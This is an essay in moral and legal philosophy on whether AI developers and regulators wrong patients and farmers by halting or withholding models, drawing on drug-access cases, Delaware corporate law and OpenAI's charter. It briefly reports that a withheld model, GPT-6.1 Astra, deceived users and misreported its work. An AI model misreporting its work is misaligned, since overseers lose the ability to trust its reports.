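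In an earlier article, *Distributing Responsibilities* (2001), Miller considers the principle that whoever is most able to help should do so. For example, the strongest swimmer should rescue someone who is drowning. He objects that this depends only on who can help now, and not on how the situation arose. The principle is also much harder to apply to medical research than to a rescue at a beach, where everybody can see who swims best and there is only one person to save. An AI developer faces thousands of diseases and has no good way to tell which of them its next model will help to cure.

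#### The forceps under the floorboards

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh open with a case that challenges the voluntary-stop test more than any of their formal arguments do. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed forceps that could save mothers and babies in difficult births. They kept the design secret for more than three generations to protect their business, hiding the instrument under drapes while they used it. A Flemish surgeon published a similar design of his own in 1723, and doctors had widely adopted it within a decade. By contrast, Volvo let other carmakers use its three-point seat belt, invented in 1959, without paying royalties.

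The Chamberlens chose to keep their technology secret, and it's tempting to say that they wronged the women who died. If they did, a private owner can owe people the benefits of a technology even without a treaty or promise.

Several features of the case make that plausible. The forceps existed and worked, and for a long time perhaps nobody else had them. Publishing one drawing would have helped every mother, so the family had no need to choose between them. The family would have lost a commercial advantage but faced no physical danger. O'Neill's objection has much less force here, because it was obvious who would bear the duty and what it would require. Someone could still defend the Chamberlens by arguing that inventors need a reward, which is why later societies offered them patents in return for publication. But that argument justifies some years of exclusive use more easily than a century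 of concealment.

So the capacity to help can probably give people a claim to that help when only one person or organization has a finished, safe remedy and can share it cheaply with everyone who needs it. If a developer had found a treatment for Ana's disease and kept the formula secret, she would have a strong complaint.

GPT-6.1 Astra wasn't a remedy for any particular problem, OpenAI had evidence that it was unreliable, and rivals sold their own models. OpenAI also couldn't share it as freely as a drawing. Each use of a model costs money to serve, and a developer that publishes a model can't later withdraw any dangerous abilities it has. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh themselves accept that developers may have to restrict knowledge that people could use for harm, and deliver the benefits through safer services instead.

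A model that nobody has trained yet is even less like the forceps. Demanding such a model is like demanding that another family of surgeons invent the forceps.

### A return for shared knowledge and labour

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also argue that developers owe something to others. Language models depend on centuries of mathematics, publicly funded universities, power grids, minerals, and a vast amount of text that other people wrote. They call this inheritance the global tree of knowledge, and give two reasons why those who profit from it must give something back.

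AI developers may owe people the benefits of AI for two reasons. First, science is a practice that lasts across generations, in which researchers take ideas from a common pool and are supposed to add their own. A company that draws heavily on the pool should therefore contribute to it. Second, miners, teachers, transport workers and taxpayers alive today all help to make AI possible, and fairness requires that everyone who contributes to a joint effort gets something from it.

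The American philosopher Robert Nozick denied that people owe anything for benefits they never asked for. If a neighbour's music drifts through the window every morning, the listener doesn't owe the neighbour a morning's entertainment in return. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that AI companies aren't passive listeners, because they collect public knowledge on an industrial scale and turn it into a product. That seems right, and contribution is in one respect a better basis for a claim than capacity, because it identifies who is owed. If Ana gave her medical scans to a public database and a developer trained a profitable model on them, she has a tie to that developer that most patients lack.

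But developers already pay wages, taxes and suppliers. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh doubt that these payments compensate people fairly, and they are probably right about a miner on starvation wages. Even so, someone would have to show that each contributor is still owed something. And some people, such as young children or the inhabitants of a remote island, have contributed nothing. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that nobody could trace everyone's contribution, so the best practical course is to spread the benefits to all. This may be a good policy, but it doesn't prove that everyone who would benefit has contributed and is owed a share.

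There is also a question of what the creditor can demand. A contributor to a joint effort can ask for a share of the proceeds. She can't usually require the others to carry on producing. Suppose Joseph's neighbours plant an orchard with cuttings from his trees and promise him some of the fruit. If they uproot the orchard because the trees turn out to be diseased, there is no fruit to share, and they haven't cheated him. OpenAI earned nothing from GPT-6.1 Astra, so the model produced no return for anyone to claim. Ana's scans might entitle her to part of what a developer earns, or to a discount on its products, but hardly to a training run that it has decided against or that a government has forbidden. (Proposals for companies to commit part of their profits in advance belong with the question of how to assign such duties.)

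Gabriel and Kasirzadeh briefly mention that developers may owe compensation to people whom they expose to risk. This counts against the charge, because a developer that stops a dangerous project imposes less risk and so owes less compensation.

### What OpenAI has promised, and to whom

A promise can give someone a claim without any institution, and OpenAI appears to have made a very large promise. The mission of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people in every area, "benefits all of humanity". OpenAI's 2018 charter went further and said that OpenAI's primary fiduciary duty was to humanity. A *fiduciary* duty is the kind a trustee owes to the people whose money she manages, so this sounds like an admission that OpenAI owes everyone something.

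In October 2025 the foundation also committed $25 billion to health and to coping with the effects of AI, without a time frame. It then pledged to give $1 billion over the next year, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). Altman wrote at the time that AI would help discover cures for diseases, as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI names leaders for its nonprofit arm*.

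Several of these statements aren't promises. Altman's remark is a prediction, and a mission states an aim. An airline whose mission is to connect the world hasn't promised a flight to every village. A promise also needs a *promisee*, someone who is given the promise and can release the speaker from it. If all of humanity is the promisee, no one person can release OpenAI, and humanity has no way of doing so together. This suggests that the charter expresses a serious purpose, but it is a poor reason to think that OpenAI has made Ana a promise.

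Even if she did, it isn't clear that withholding GPT-6.1 Astra broke OpenAI's promise. OpenAI said it would make sure the technology benefits people, which is compatible with withholding a model that deceives its users. It never said it would build every model as fast as it could.

It is clearer who was promised the foundation's grants. In September 2026 the foundation announced more than $125 million for scientific data on health (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026, *Public Data for Health*). One grant pays for open data on how the body absorbs drugs, another for publishing the records of failed drug programmes, and a third for a University of North Carolina project on personalised cancer vaccines. If the foundation signed an agreement with the university and then refused to pay, the university would have a claim to the money. That leaves open whether cancer patients would have a claim too.

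The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a similar case in *Are There Any Natural Rights?* (1955). A man promises a friend that he will look after the friend's elderly mother while the friend is away. The mother would benefit, but Hart thought the right belonged to the friend, who had received the promise and could release the man from it. Contract law does let an outsider sue if the parties meant to give that outsider an enforceable right, but a grant for data that any researcher may use is unlikely to give such a right to each patient who might gain from the research. Ana's position is also weaker than the mother's, because no agreement mentions her and the foundation's first health programme, on Alzheimer's disease, may have nothing to do with her illness.

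One can still criticise how little the foundation has given. Its interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and it gave about $41 million in grants that year, or about 0.025% of its holdings, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Most of the wealth is in shares of a company that hasn't yet gone public, which are harder to spend than cash. Giving has also risen sharply since then. By December 2026 the foundation had approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out hundreds of millions, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元*. A charity this rich would fail in its purpose if it gave almost nothing, though whether anyone could hold it to account for that is a legal question.

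### Who can sue

In 2025 OpenAI's commercial arm became a *public benefit corporation*, a company that seeks profit but also names a public purpose in its founding document. The OpenAI Foundation received a 26% stake, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). Delaware law governs the company, and two sections of the state's corporate code are directly relevant to Ana's case.

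Section 365 requires directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit that the company has named. Ana might be one of the people affected, or she might gain from the public benefit. But under the same section, directors owe no duty to anyone because of that person's interest in the public benefit or because the company's conduct affects their interests. In Hohfeld's terms, the directors owe their duty to the company and its shareholders, even though it concerns people like Ana. They can easily satisfy it, since their decision only has to be informed, free of conflicts of interest, and one that some person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve. A decision to shelve a model that misreported its work would surely meet this standard.

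Under Section 367, only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company's shares may sue to enforce the balance. At the $1.25 trillion valuation that OpenAI was seeking in November 2026, 2% would be worth $25 billion. Once a company is listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. A patients' charity could conceivably buy that many after OpenAI goes public, but it would be suing as a shareholder, and Ana's illness would give her no right to sue.

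The foundation's own assets are subject to different rules. Because a charity serves the public and not named owners, American law makes the state attorney general responsible for seeing that it uses its money for its charitable purpose. The attorneys general of Delaware and California used this authority when OpenAI restructured, and the resulting agreement kept the nonprofit's board in charge of the company. Delaware also required the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. That makes it harder still to argue that OpenAI was legally bound to release GPT-6.1 Astra, since directors who honestly judged that release would endanger the mission had to disregard the lost revenue.

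American courts generally would not let Ana sue the foundation herself, because then any member of the public could sue a charity. They make some exceptions for small, well-defined groups. In 1990, for example, a court in Washington, D.C. let elderly widows sue a charity whose purpose was to run a home for women like them. Humanity is not such a group. Ana can write to an attorney general, who may or may not investigate. The foundation does have a duty to use its wealth for the public good, and a public official can enforce it, but that doesn't give Ana a claim to a model.

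### What human rights standards ask of companies

Under the UN *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, companies, including AI developers, should respect human rights throughout their operations. This means they should avoid infringing rights and address any harm in which they are involved. They may also support rights in other ways, but the Principles treat that as optional and don't let companies offset harm in one place with good works in another. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy et al., 2026) explains that states still bear most of the formal legal obligations.

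Under these Principles, a developer whose chatbot gave Ana dangerous medical advice would have to prevent and remedy the harm, but a developer that never trained a useful medical model would have infringed no one's rights. The Principles count omissions among a company's activities, but these are failures that contribute to harm, such as neglecting to fix a fault that puts users in danger. Withholding a product doesn't normally reduce anyone's existing enjoyment of a right.

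John Ruggie, who drafted the Principles, considered asking more of companies that could do more, but decided against it. In a 2010 report he warned that a rich company in a poor country might then have to take over one government task after another. The company would have no democratic mandate for this work, and the state would have less reason to develop its own services. His worry applies to Joseph. If OpenAI had to supply advice to every farmer whose ministry had failed, the ministry could go on failing without consequences, and Joseph would depend on a foreign company that he can't vote out.

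Paul Hunt, then the UN expert on the right to health, went well beyond the restraint that Ruggie asked for. His non-binding 2008 guidelines on access to medicines set out duties for drug companies to help. Hunt said they should consider ways to make their medicines affordable to as many people as possible, for example by charging less in poorer countries. He also said they should license other manufacturers to produce medicines for low-income and middle-income countries, and contribute to research on neglected diseases.

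Hunt's reason for singling out drug companies shows how far they can be compared with AI developers. In a 2009 report on GlaxoSmithKline, he argued that a patent on a life-saving medicine brings responsibilities, and greater ones if public laboratories helped develop it. The patent lets one company stop everyone else from making the medicine. If that company then prices patients out, it keeps them from something others could have supplied. This is close to the case of the forceps, except that the company relies on patent law rather than secrecy.

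A developer that keeps its model secret doesn't have the same power, because its competitors are still free to train their own. If one company came to control an AI system that hospitals couldn't do without, Hunt's reasoning would apply much more strongly. In the meantime, a developer could voluntarily adopt some of his guidelines. Joseph would benefit most, since a lower price for poor countries, or a licence for a local firm to adapt the model to his language, could give him the adviser he needs.

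Ana would gain less. Under the guideline on neglected diseases, a company should contribute to research but may choose which diseases to study and how much to spend. The guidelines on price and licensing concern medicines that already exist, and she is waiting for one that doesn't. They also don't require a company to sell a product that has failed its safety tests. A drug company that abandons a pill because trial patients developed liver damage hasn't failed the people who were hoping for it.

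## Whether a regulator wrongs the people its restrictions leave unhelped

Everybody knows which public body ordered the halt, so Ana knows whom to accuse. She asks only that it not stop people who might help her. O'Neill's objection to rights to goods and services doesn't apply to this demand, because O'Neill agrees that everyone can owe everyone else a duty to refrain. If anyone wrongs Ana by restricting AI, it is most plausibly the regulator.

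It is hard to say what counts as getting in the way. An official who stops a nurse carrying Ana's medicine at the door of her room plainly does. An official who stops a computation in another country might prevent the medicine from ever existing, but it's less clear that he has gotten in the way of anyone who was trying to help her.

### Blocking a rescue

A man jumps from a burning building. A firefighter has put a net underneath him, and the man's enemy pulls it away. The enemy didn't start the fire and never touches the man, but it would be strange to say that he merely let the man die. The philosopher Jeff McMahan gives this example in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, where he looks for the criteria that separate killing from letting die when someone removes aid or protection.

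Whether removing protection counts as doing harm depends partly on who removes it. If a firefighter sets up a net for a falling man but then moves it to catch five other people, most of us would say that he let the first man die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* sets out the rule that McMahan draws from such cases. Someone who withdraws protection merely allows the harm if he provided the protection himself and it either needs more from him to keep working or hasn't started working yet. Otherwise he does the harm. Suppose a man's accountant is about to send a large donation to a starving village by mistake, and the man phones to cancel it. By this rule he lets the villagers die, because the money was his and hadn't reached them.

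A medicines agency doesn't make the drugs it keeps off the market. So by McMahan's rule, when it stops a company from supplying a dying patient, it is more like the enemy than the firefighter, even if its motives are good.

But the rule also lets several people count as a team. If the state owns Ana's hospital, one could therefore say that the state is withholding its own aid before it reaches her, and so merely lets her die. If the hospital is private, the same official harms her by signing the same refusal. This is an odd result for regulators, because Ana's complaint surely doesn't depend on who owns the hospital.

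Matthew Hanser avoids this by putting such cases in their own category, *preventing people from being saved*. He thinks that doing this harms the victim and infringes a right to non-interference, but is otherwise no worse than letting the victim die. He thinks it is worse if the person blocks something the victim needs without owning it. That counts against a regulator, who owns neither the drug nor the hospital. However, Hanser applies the category only if a rescue was already going to save the victim unless something intervened. He also notes that someone who thwarts a rescuer has a morally significant relation to both the rescuer and the victim, which fits the earlier distinction between the developer's claim and Ana's.

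Other philosophers classify these cases differently. Warren Quinn treats every removal of a safety net as doing harm. Samuel Rickless, following Philippa Foot, treats them all as allowing harm. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland put them between doing and allowing, and argue that people must sacrifice more to avoid removing a net than to avoid merely letting someone fall, though less than to avoid pushing him. They disagree about how strong a reason a person needs to block a rescue, but none of them thinks a person may block one for no reason. So if a regulator blocks Ana's rescue, it has to justify doing so, but we still have to ask whether there was a rescue to block.

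### Flanigan's case against drug regulators

The philosopher Jessica Flanigan argues in "Responsibility and Regulation", a chapter of her book *Pharmaceutical Freedom* (2018), that officials kill patients when they keep them from unapproved drugs. She imagines six people dying of a disease in a hospital room. They invite Mark to bring them a drug that doctors expect to cure one patient in six and kill one in six. In one version, Gloria, who plays the regulator, confirms what Mark has told them about the risks and lets him in. The drug cures one patient and kills another, and the other four die of their disease. In the other, Gloria delays Mark, and all six die.

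Flanigan says that Gloria kills Peter in the second version and harms the other five by taking away their one-in-six chance. In the first version, Mark doesn't wrong Patty, because she knowingly accepted the risk. Flanigan argues that patients can consent to a dangerous drug but never consented to a dangerous regulation.

She thinks a person can kill by doing nothing, as when a nurse deliberately stops feeding helpless patients. In her view, people who kill typically violate someone's right to non-interference and are responsible for doing so, whereas people who let others die fail to provide aid. She therefore has to show that patients have a right to non-interference that covers unapproved drugs.

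Flanigan bases the right to self-medicate on informed consent. Doctors may not treat a competent patient against her will, even if she is foolish to refuse, because she has authority over her own body. Flanigan thinks this authority extends to the drugs she takes. In Cato Unbound's *Respect Patients’ Choices to Self-Medicate* (2017), she considers the objection that a ban on *selling* a drug interferes only with the seller. She answers that an official can violate a person's right by forbidding others to supply what that person needs to exercise it, just as a law against providing abortions restricts a woman's right to end her pregnancy even if it penalizes only doctors.

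This step, which Ana was missing, explains how interfering with a provider can wrong the person the provider wanted to serve, without treating the provider's claim as that person's own. Flanigan also limits the right, which entitles patients to buy medicine without government interference but not to get it cheaply.

Still, her argument starts from the right and infers the killing from it. For example, she says that a border guard who turns away a boat kills the refugees who then drown, assuming they have a right to asylum. Someone who accuses an AI regulator of murder therefore has to establish that patients had a right to the model before using the word "kill", and a right to decide what goes into one's own body covers a pill more obviously than a data centre.

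Jonathan Anomaly, in *Pharmaceutical Freedom*, a review of the book, objects that building codes and traffic laws would also "kill" people by Flanigan's reasoning, since under any set of rules some people die who would have lived under another. He suggests judging an agency by whether its rules benefit most people most of the time, so that everyone has reason to accept them in advance. Flanigan could reply that a building code doesn't stop a doctor from giving a dying woman a drug. That seems a fair defence of her argument about medicines, but it makes the argument harder to use against a halt on training. Like a building code, the halt applies to an industry and doesn't withhold an available remedy from a particular patient.

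Her theory also has an exception for drugs that endanger other people. Anomaly reports that she would let governments restrict antibiotics, because careless use breeds resistant bacteria, and would let them require vaccination. In Cato Unbound's *Often, Doctor Knows Best* (2017), the bioethicist Craig Klugman presses the same concern against her, arguing that some drugs harm people besides the patient who takes them. If training a model might help someone to engineer a virus, the consent of every patient in the world wouldn't cover the people who caught it. Flanigan's argument therefore can't condemn a halt until somebody has looked at the danger to third parties. (How great that danger must be is a question for the discussion of safety duties.)

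### Abigail Alliance v. von Eschenbach

American judges considered a claim much like Flanigan's when the Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs sued the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) after the death of Abigail Burroughs, who had founded the group with her father. Burroughs was a University of Virginia student who died of cancer in 2001 at 21, according to SCOTUSblog. Her oncologist had thought an unapproved drug, cetuximab, might work against her head and neck cancer, but only colon cancer patients could get it, through clinical trials. The FDA approved it for head and neck cancer in 2006.

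According to the D.C. Circuit (2006), the federal appeals court in Washington, the Alliance wanted judges to stop the FDA from barring the sale of certain drugs to mentally competent, terminally ill adults who had no approved treatment left. The request covered only drugs that had passed Phase I, the earliest stage of testing in people. The Alliance didn't ask the government to pay for them.

The D.C. Circuit's *Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs v. Eschenbach* (2007) describes Phase I as a trial in twenty to eighty people, mainly to find out whether a drug is safe enough for further testing. Two further phases can involve several thousand people, and the Alliance alleged that the whole process took nearly seven years on average. The FDA already made exceptions for some seriously ill patients, but the Alliance complained that these were small and that companies were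 discouraged from taking part because they couldn't profit. The FDA answered that most experimental cancer drugs could be lethally toxic, and that patients needed a reasonable estimate of the risks before deciding whether to take them.

A district judge dismissed the suit in 2004. In May 2006 an appeals panel reversed that decision two to one, with Judge Thomas Griffith dissenting. Judge Judith Rogers wrote that the Constitution's Due Process Clause, which forbids the government to deprive anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law, protects such a patient's informed access to drugs that have passed Phase I. The panel sent the case back to the lower court to decide whether the FDA's policy served an interest strong enough to justify it, and left the policy in force in the meantime.

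The full court then reheard the case and in August 2007 found, by eight votes to two, no fundamental right of access to experimental drugs, as FDA Law Blog's *D.C. Circuit Court Rules in Abigail Alliance Case* (2007) reports. American courts recognise an unwritten right as fundamental only if it is deeply rooted in the country's history and tradition. The Alliance argued that before 1962 the government had left doctors and patients to judge whether medicines worked. Griffith, writing for the majority, replied that the government also kept these drugs off the market because nobody had proved them *safe*, and that Americans had regulated dangerous drugs since Virginia passed a law on excessive dispensing in 1736.

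The Alliance also appealed to an old rule of American law on interference with rescue, under which someone who intentionally prevents another person from giving necessary aid can be liable for the resulting harm. The majority answered that the rule protects aid that is *necessary* to prevent harm, and doubted that it could override the scientific process for finding out whether a drug helps at all. This answer is close to Hanser's requirement that a rescue be in the offing.

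Rogers dissented, joined by Chief Judge Douglas Ginsburg, the other member of the 2006 majority. She thought the court had misidentified the right at issue by looking for a tradition of access to experimental drugs, when the patients were claiming a right to try to save their own lives. She found it startling that the Constitution should protect decisions about marrying and raising children but not this right. In January 2008 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

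The majority decided a question about American constitutional history, and a moral right doesn't need a long legal tradition. Its point about necessary aid is harder to dismiss, since an official who blocks a useless drug hasn't prevented anybody from being saved. Flanigan would answer that the patient loses a chance, which can be valuable even if the drug later fails. She describes Adam Askew, a seventeen-year-old with liver disease, whose doctor wanted to give him the unapproved drug defibrotide. His symptoms weren't severe enough for him to join a trial, and he died in 2008. A study released the next year found that the drug cured 36% of younger patients with less severe symptoms. If Askew's chance was about one in three, losing it was a real loss, even if nobody can say whether he would have lived.

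The FDA also feared that patients would stop volunteering for trials if they could get the drugs elsewhere. Flanigan quotes the law professor Eugene Volokh's reply that if a study needs 200 patients and 10,000 want the drug, there is little reason to restrict all 10,000. Volokh's argument suggests that people whom a trial has turned away have an especially good complaint, though it doesn't show that the FDA should have approved every request.

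### Hristozov v. Bulgaria

The patients in *Hristozov and Others v. Bulgaria* (2012) had terminal cancer, and ordinary treatment had failed. A Canadian company offered them an experimental product, MBVax Coley Fluid, free of charge in return for information about its effects. Bulgarian law allowed the use of an unauthorised medicine only if another country had authorised it, and no country had authorised this one, although several had let individual patients use it. The Bulgarian authorities refused permission. Some of the patients had died by the time the European Court of Human Rights gave its judgment, and relatives carried on their complaints.

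The court accepted that the right to respect for private life, in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, covers a patient's choice of treatment. It thought the complaint could be described either as Bulgaria interfering with the patients' choice or as Bulgaria failing to set up a suitable system for people in their position. This is very nearly the difference between a right to non-interference and a right to a service. The court said it didn't need to choose between the two descriptions, because under either one it had to ask whether Bulgaria had struck a fair balance between the patients' interests and the public's.

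The court found no violation, by four votes to three. It saw a clear trend among European states towards allowing unauthorised medicines in exceptional cases, but no settled principles about when to allow them, so each state had wide discretion. Bulgaria had chosen to require that another country authorise the medicine first. The majority thought a state could reasonably draw the line there, though it might have drawn it elsewhere.

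The court rejected the other complaints by five votes to two. It held that Article 2, which protects the right to life, didn't require Bulgaria to regulate unauthorised medicines in any particular way. It also held that refusing access to a product whose safety and effectiveness were still in doubt didn't count as inflicting suffering under Article 3, which bans inhuman treatment.

The four-to-three vote suggests that the patients had a serious complaint. A supplier had offered a product that already existed, and their own state blocked access to it. One could agree with the three dissenting judges that Bulgaria should have found a way to allow it. But if such a direct refusal can be lawful, a patient whose connection to a halted training run is far more remote has little hope in the same court.

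### The Right to Try Act

In May 2018 the US Congress gave the Alliance much of what the judges had refused it. Under the Right to Try Act, a patient with a life-threatening disease who has exhausted the approved treatments and can't join a trial may take a drug that has passed Phase I without the FDA's permission. The patient still needs a doctor, and a company willing to supply the drug. The Act removed a prohibition without giving patients a claim to the drug. It protects a company from lawsuits for refusing to supply it, and records the Senate's view that the Act creates no "positive right" for anyone.

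Companies have supplied very few drugs under the Right to Try Act. The FDA's first count listed twelve from the Act's passage to the end of 2022. Because it counted drugs rather than patients, it shows only roughly how many people benefited. The FDA's older scheme for the same purpose, expanded access, receives more than a thousand requests a year, and the agency says it allows about 99% of them. For most patients, the FDA's permission evidently wasn't the main obstacle. A company may refuse to supply a drug because it has little to spare, or because it fears that a death outside its trial will damage a promising drug's prospects.

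Even the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that wants to abolish the FDA's veto, called Right to Try laws "largely symbolic" in April 2026. Supporters of self-medication can point out that companies still need the FDA's approval to sell a drug widely, and might avoid anything that could complicate approval. That is plausible, and low use of the laws doesn't show that the old ban wronged nobody. If Abigail had found a willing company, the ban would have mattered a great deal to her. But the figures do show that a patient gains little from a right against the regulator when no company will supply the drug.

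### A finished tool and an unfinished model

Now suppose a developer has finished an AI tool that reads medical scans. It can't cure Ana's disease, but it detects the blood clots that often kill people with it, early enough for doctors to treat them. Her hospital has bought the tool and wants to use it on her this week, and she agrees. But the regulator refuses to approve it, and the law forbids hospitals from using unapproved tools.

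Here Ana has a good claim against being blocked. Her case has every element of Flanigan's hospital room, including the remedy, the person offering it and the patient who wants it. A rescue is in the offing in Hanser's sense, and the regulator doesn't own what she needs. Even if the official has only declined to sign, the state imposed the ban that only his signature can lift, so the state as a whole is blocking the hospital. This doesn't prove that the refusal is wrong, because the tool may miss so many clots that doctors who trusted it would do worse than without it. But the regulator owes Ana herself a justification, since it is keeping this hospital from treating her.

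A twelve-month halt on training a general model affects her through a much longer series of decisions. Before the model could lead to a treatment for her, people would have to decide all of the following:

1. The developer completes the training run and doesn't abandon it.
2. The developer releases the model, at least to researchers.
3. A laboratory chooses to use it on Ana's disease instead of another.
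4. A company or a public fund pays to develop what the laboratory finds.
5. An ethics board allows trials in people, and enough patients volunteer.
6. A medicines regulator approves the treatment.
7. Her health service pays for it, and her doctor prescribes it.

Someone other than the regulator who ordered the halt makes each decision, and most of these people are free to say no. OpenAI said no at the second decision when it scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra. Suppose each of the seven decisions has an 80% chance of going Ana's way if the earlier ones did. The chance that all seven do is 0.8⁷, or about 21%. If the research has a one in fifty chance of finding a treatment that works, her overall chance is about one in 240. These numbers are invented, and a real estimate might be far lower.

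If testing takes about seven years, as the Abigail Alliance alleged, a drug that the model helped to discover in its first month would reach pharmacies long after Ana's death. She might get it sooner through early access, but she would be very unlikely to get it within the twelve months of the halt. The patients who lose most from a year's halt are probably people who will be dying several years from now and would have had the treatment a year earlier without the halt. Most of them are alive today, and many don't know they will fall ill.

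### Where the claim fails

To find where Ana no longer has a claim, we can imagine a regulator interfering at different points in this series, starting from the end. If an official stops her doctor from prescribing an approved drug, he plainly interferes with her treatment. If he stops a company from selling her an unapproved drug, she is in Abigail's position. If he closes a trial that has offered her a place, she can still identify people who were about to treat her.

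Ana's case is weaker when the regulator intervenes earlier in the series. Suppose a laboratory has chosen to work on her disease, and the regulator forbids it to use an existing model. The laboratory wants to help people like her, though it hasn't offered her anything and may find nothing. One could argue either way about whether the regulator wrongs her. But if the regulator halts the model's training, no laboratory has yet decided to use that model on her disease. The developer is willing to train a model, but that doesn't mean it is willing to help Ana. Her claim therefore fails at the third decision, the first at which somebody would have had to choose her disease.

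The claim can hold even though the people in the series, like the hospital with the scanning tool, are free to change their minds. A right against being blocked from help requires an offer of help, but the offer can be revocable. If a friend offers to drive Ana to hospital, he may withdraw the offer, but a stranger who slashes his tyres still wrongs her as well as him. Likewise, a developer's freedom to stop voluntarily doesn't settle whether a regulator may stop it.

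A person has a stronger complaint when a restriction stops someone who was already committed or ready to help them, whether we call the restriction a halt on training or a refusal of approval. Suppose the developer had agreed with a laboratory to train a model on data about Ana's disease, and the laboratory had already enrolled her in a study that would use the results. A halt that covered this model would interrupt people who had committed themselves to helping her, so she would have a much stronger complaint. Similarly, if a farmers' cooperative is ready to put a finished adviser on Joseph's telephone and an official forbids it, he can complain about the official, but a halt on frontier training would not stop the cooperative.

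#### Whether a long chain removes the duty

An opponent of restrictions could reply that all these steps only make the benefit less likely, which might weaken the regulator's duty but needn't remove it. If a factory releases a chemical that gives each of its neighbours a one-in-100,000 chance of cancer, the low odds don't excuse it. Nor does the length of the chain, if the chemical passes through a river, a reservoir and a water company before it reaches anyone's kitchen.

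This reply is right about probability. Flanigan says that Gloria harms the patients by taking away a one-in-six chance, and there is nothing special about that number. A thief who steals Ana's lottery ticket wrongs her even if the ticket had one chance in ten million of winning. Supporters of AI restrictions also have reason to agree, because many of the dangers they fear depend on other people's decisions too. A released model designs a virus only if some criminal asks it to. If a long chain of other people's decisions always removed a duty, it would remove many safety duties as well.

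But the thief takes a ticket that Ana already owns. If the authorities close the lottery before she has bought one, she also loses a chance of winning, perhaps at exactly the same odds, but they have taken nothing of hers. The factory's neighbours are like the ticket's owner, because the chemical damages their bodies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Fiona Woollard's view that this makes the difference, because a person does harm when a complete sequence of events leads from her behaviour to an unwanted effect on something that belongs to the victim. An untrained model doesn't belong to Ana as her body does, and no one has offered her its results.

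The opponent can try again by considering all patients together. A halt might impose only a tiny loss on each patient, yet make it almost certain that some of the many millions will die who would have lived. Officials know this when they sign the order. They also can't defend themselves by saying that nobody can name those patients, since someone who plants a bomb in a station wrongs whoever is there when it explodes.

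The size of the total loss is a very good reason to keep a halt short, and a regulator who ignored it would be behaving badly. But adding up many people's losses doesn't give any of them a claim they didn't already have. Even before anyone knew who the bomb's victims would be, each had a right not to be blown up. Each future patient has an interest in medical progress, but has a claim only if the halt has interrupted somebody's help for people with their disease. That isn't true of Ana, but it may be true of a few patients, perhaps because a laboratory has already planned its work around the next model. An exemption for such work would meet their complaint without ending the halt for everyone else.

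### What right-to-compute laws protect

Some American legislators have tried to protect AI development directly. Montana's Right to Compute Act, which Governor Greg Gianforte signed in April 2025, protects the private ownership and use of computing resources for lawful purposes. The state government can restrict these only if it shows that the restriction is necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. The Act also requires a risk management policy where an AI system controls critical infrastructure such as a power plant.

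The right belongs to whoever owns or uses the computers. If Montana halted training at a data centre near Billings, the company running it could go to court and make the state justify the restriction. Ana couldn't, even if she lived next door, and the Act doesn't require anyone to compute anything for her.

If she wanted to run a medical model on her own laptop and the state forbade it, she would have a right of her own under the Act. Joseph, if he farmed in Montana, could likewise object to a ban on using an AI adviser installed on his phone.

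Even a developer gets only limited protection. A state law can't block a valid federal halt, because federal law takes precedence. The twelve-month halt in Ana's case would almost certainly have to be national to have much effect. Montana could also order a halt itself if it proved that the danger was grave and that no narrower rule would do. The company would then lose its case on the evidence about the danger, and the evidence about Ana's disease might never come up.

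## How a duty to provide AI's benefits could be assigned

Nobody owes Joseph a telephone adviser today, but his parliament could pass a law requiring someone to provide one. O'Neill objects that nobody has assigned this duty, yet people regularly assign duties through contracts, budgets and treaties. Some of the most instructive attempts to assign a duty concern vaccines.

### Five questions

Suppose Joseph's parliament passes an Advice for Farmers Act. To give him a claim he can use, the Act has to answer five questions:

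- Who owes it? The agriculture ministry.
- To whom? Every registered farmer with less than two hectares.
- What? Free telephone advice on sowing and pests, in the farmer's own language.
- When does it fall due? By 1 March each year, before planting.
- Who enforces it? A district tribunal, which can order the ministry to provide the service or pay compensation.

If the Act required the ministry to "promote agricultural advice" without specifying for whom, the ministry would have a duty but Joseph would have no claim. If it set no date, the ministry could delay sending his adviser indefinitely.

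Tom would still owe Lena her forty euros if every court in the country were closed, so a claim can exist even if nobody will enforce it. But Joseph would be unwise to plan his season around such a claim.

In practice, the duty is often owed to an organisation. Patients and farmers are then like the elderly mother in Hart's example, who benefits from a promise made to someone else.

### Vaccines in return for virus samples

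Companies that make influenza vaccines need samples of new viruses, which laboratories around the world collect and share through a network coordinated by the World Health Organization (WHO). In 2007 Indonesia, which had many cases of avian influenza, refused to keep sending samples because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. Four years later, WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which attaches conditions to the samples.

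A vaccine maker that wants the samples signs a contract with WHO and chooses its obligations from a list. For example, it can promise to donate part of the vaccine it makes in the next pandemic, or to reserve part for WHO at an affordable price. Companies that use the network also help pay for pandemic preparation. According to WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*, the organization has collected $350 million from these companies and signed more than 100 of the contracts, which secure about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production.

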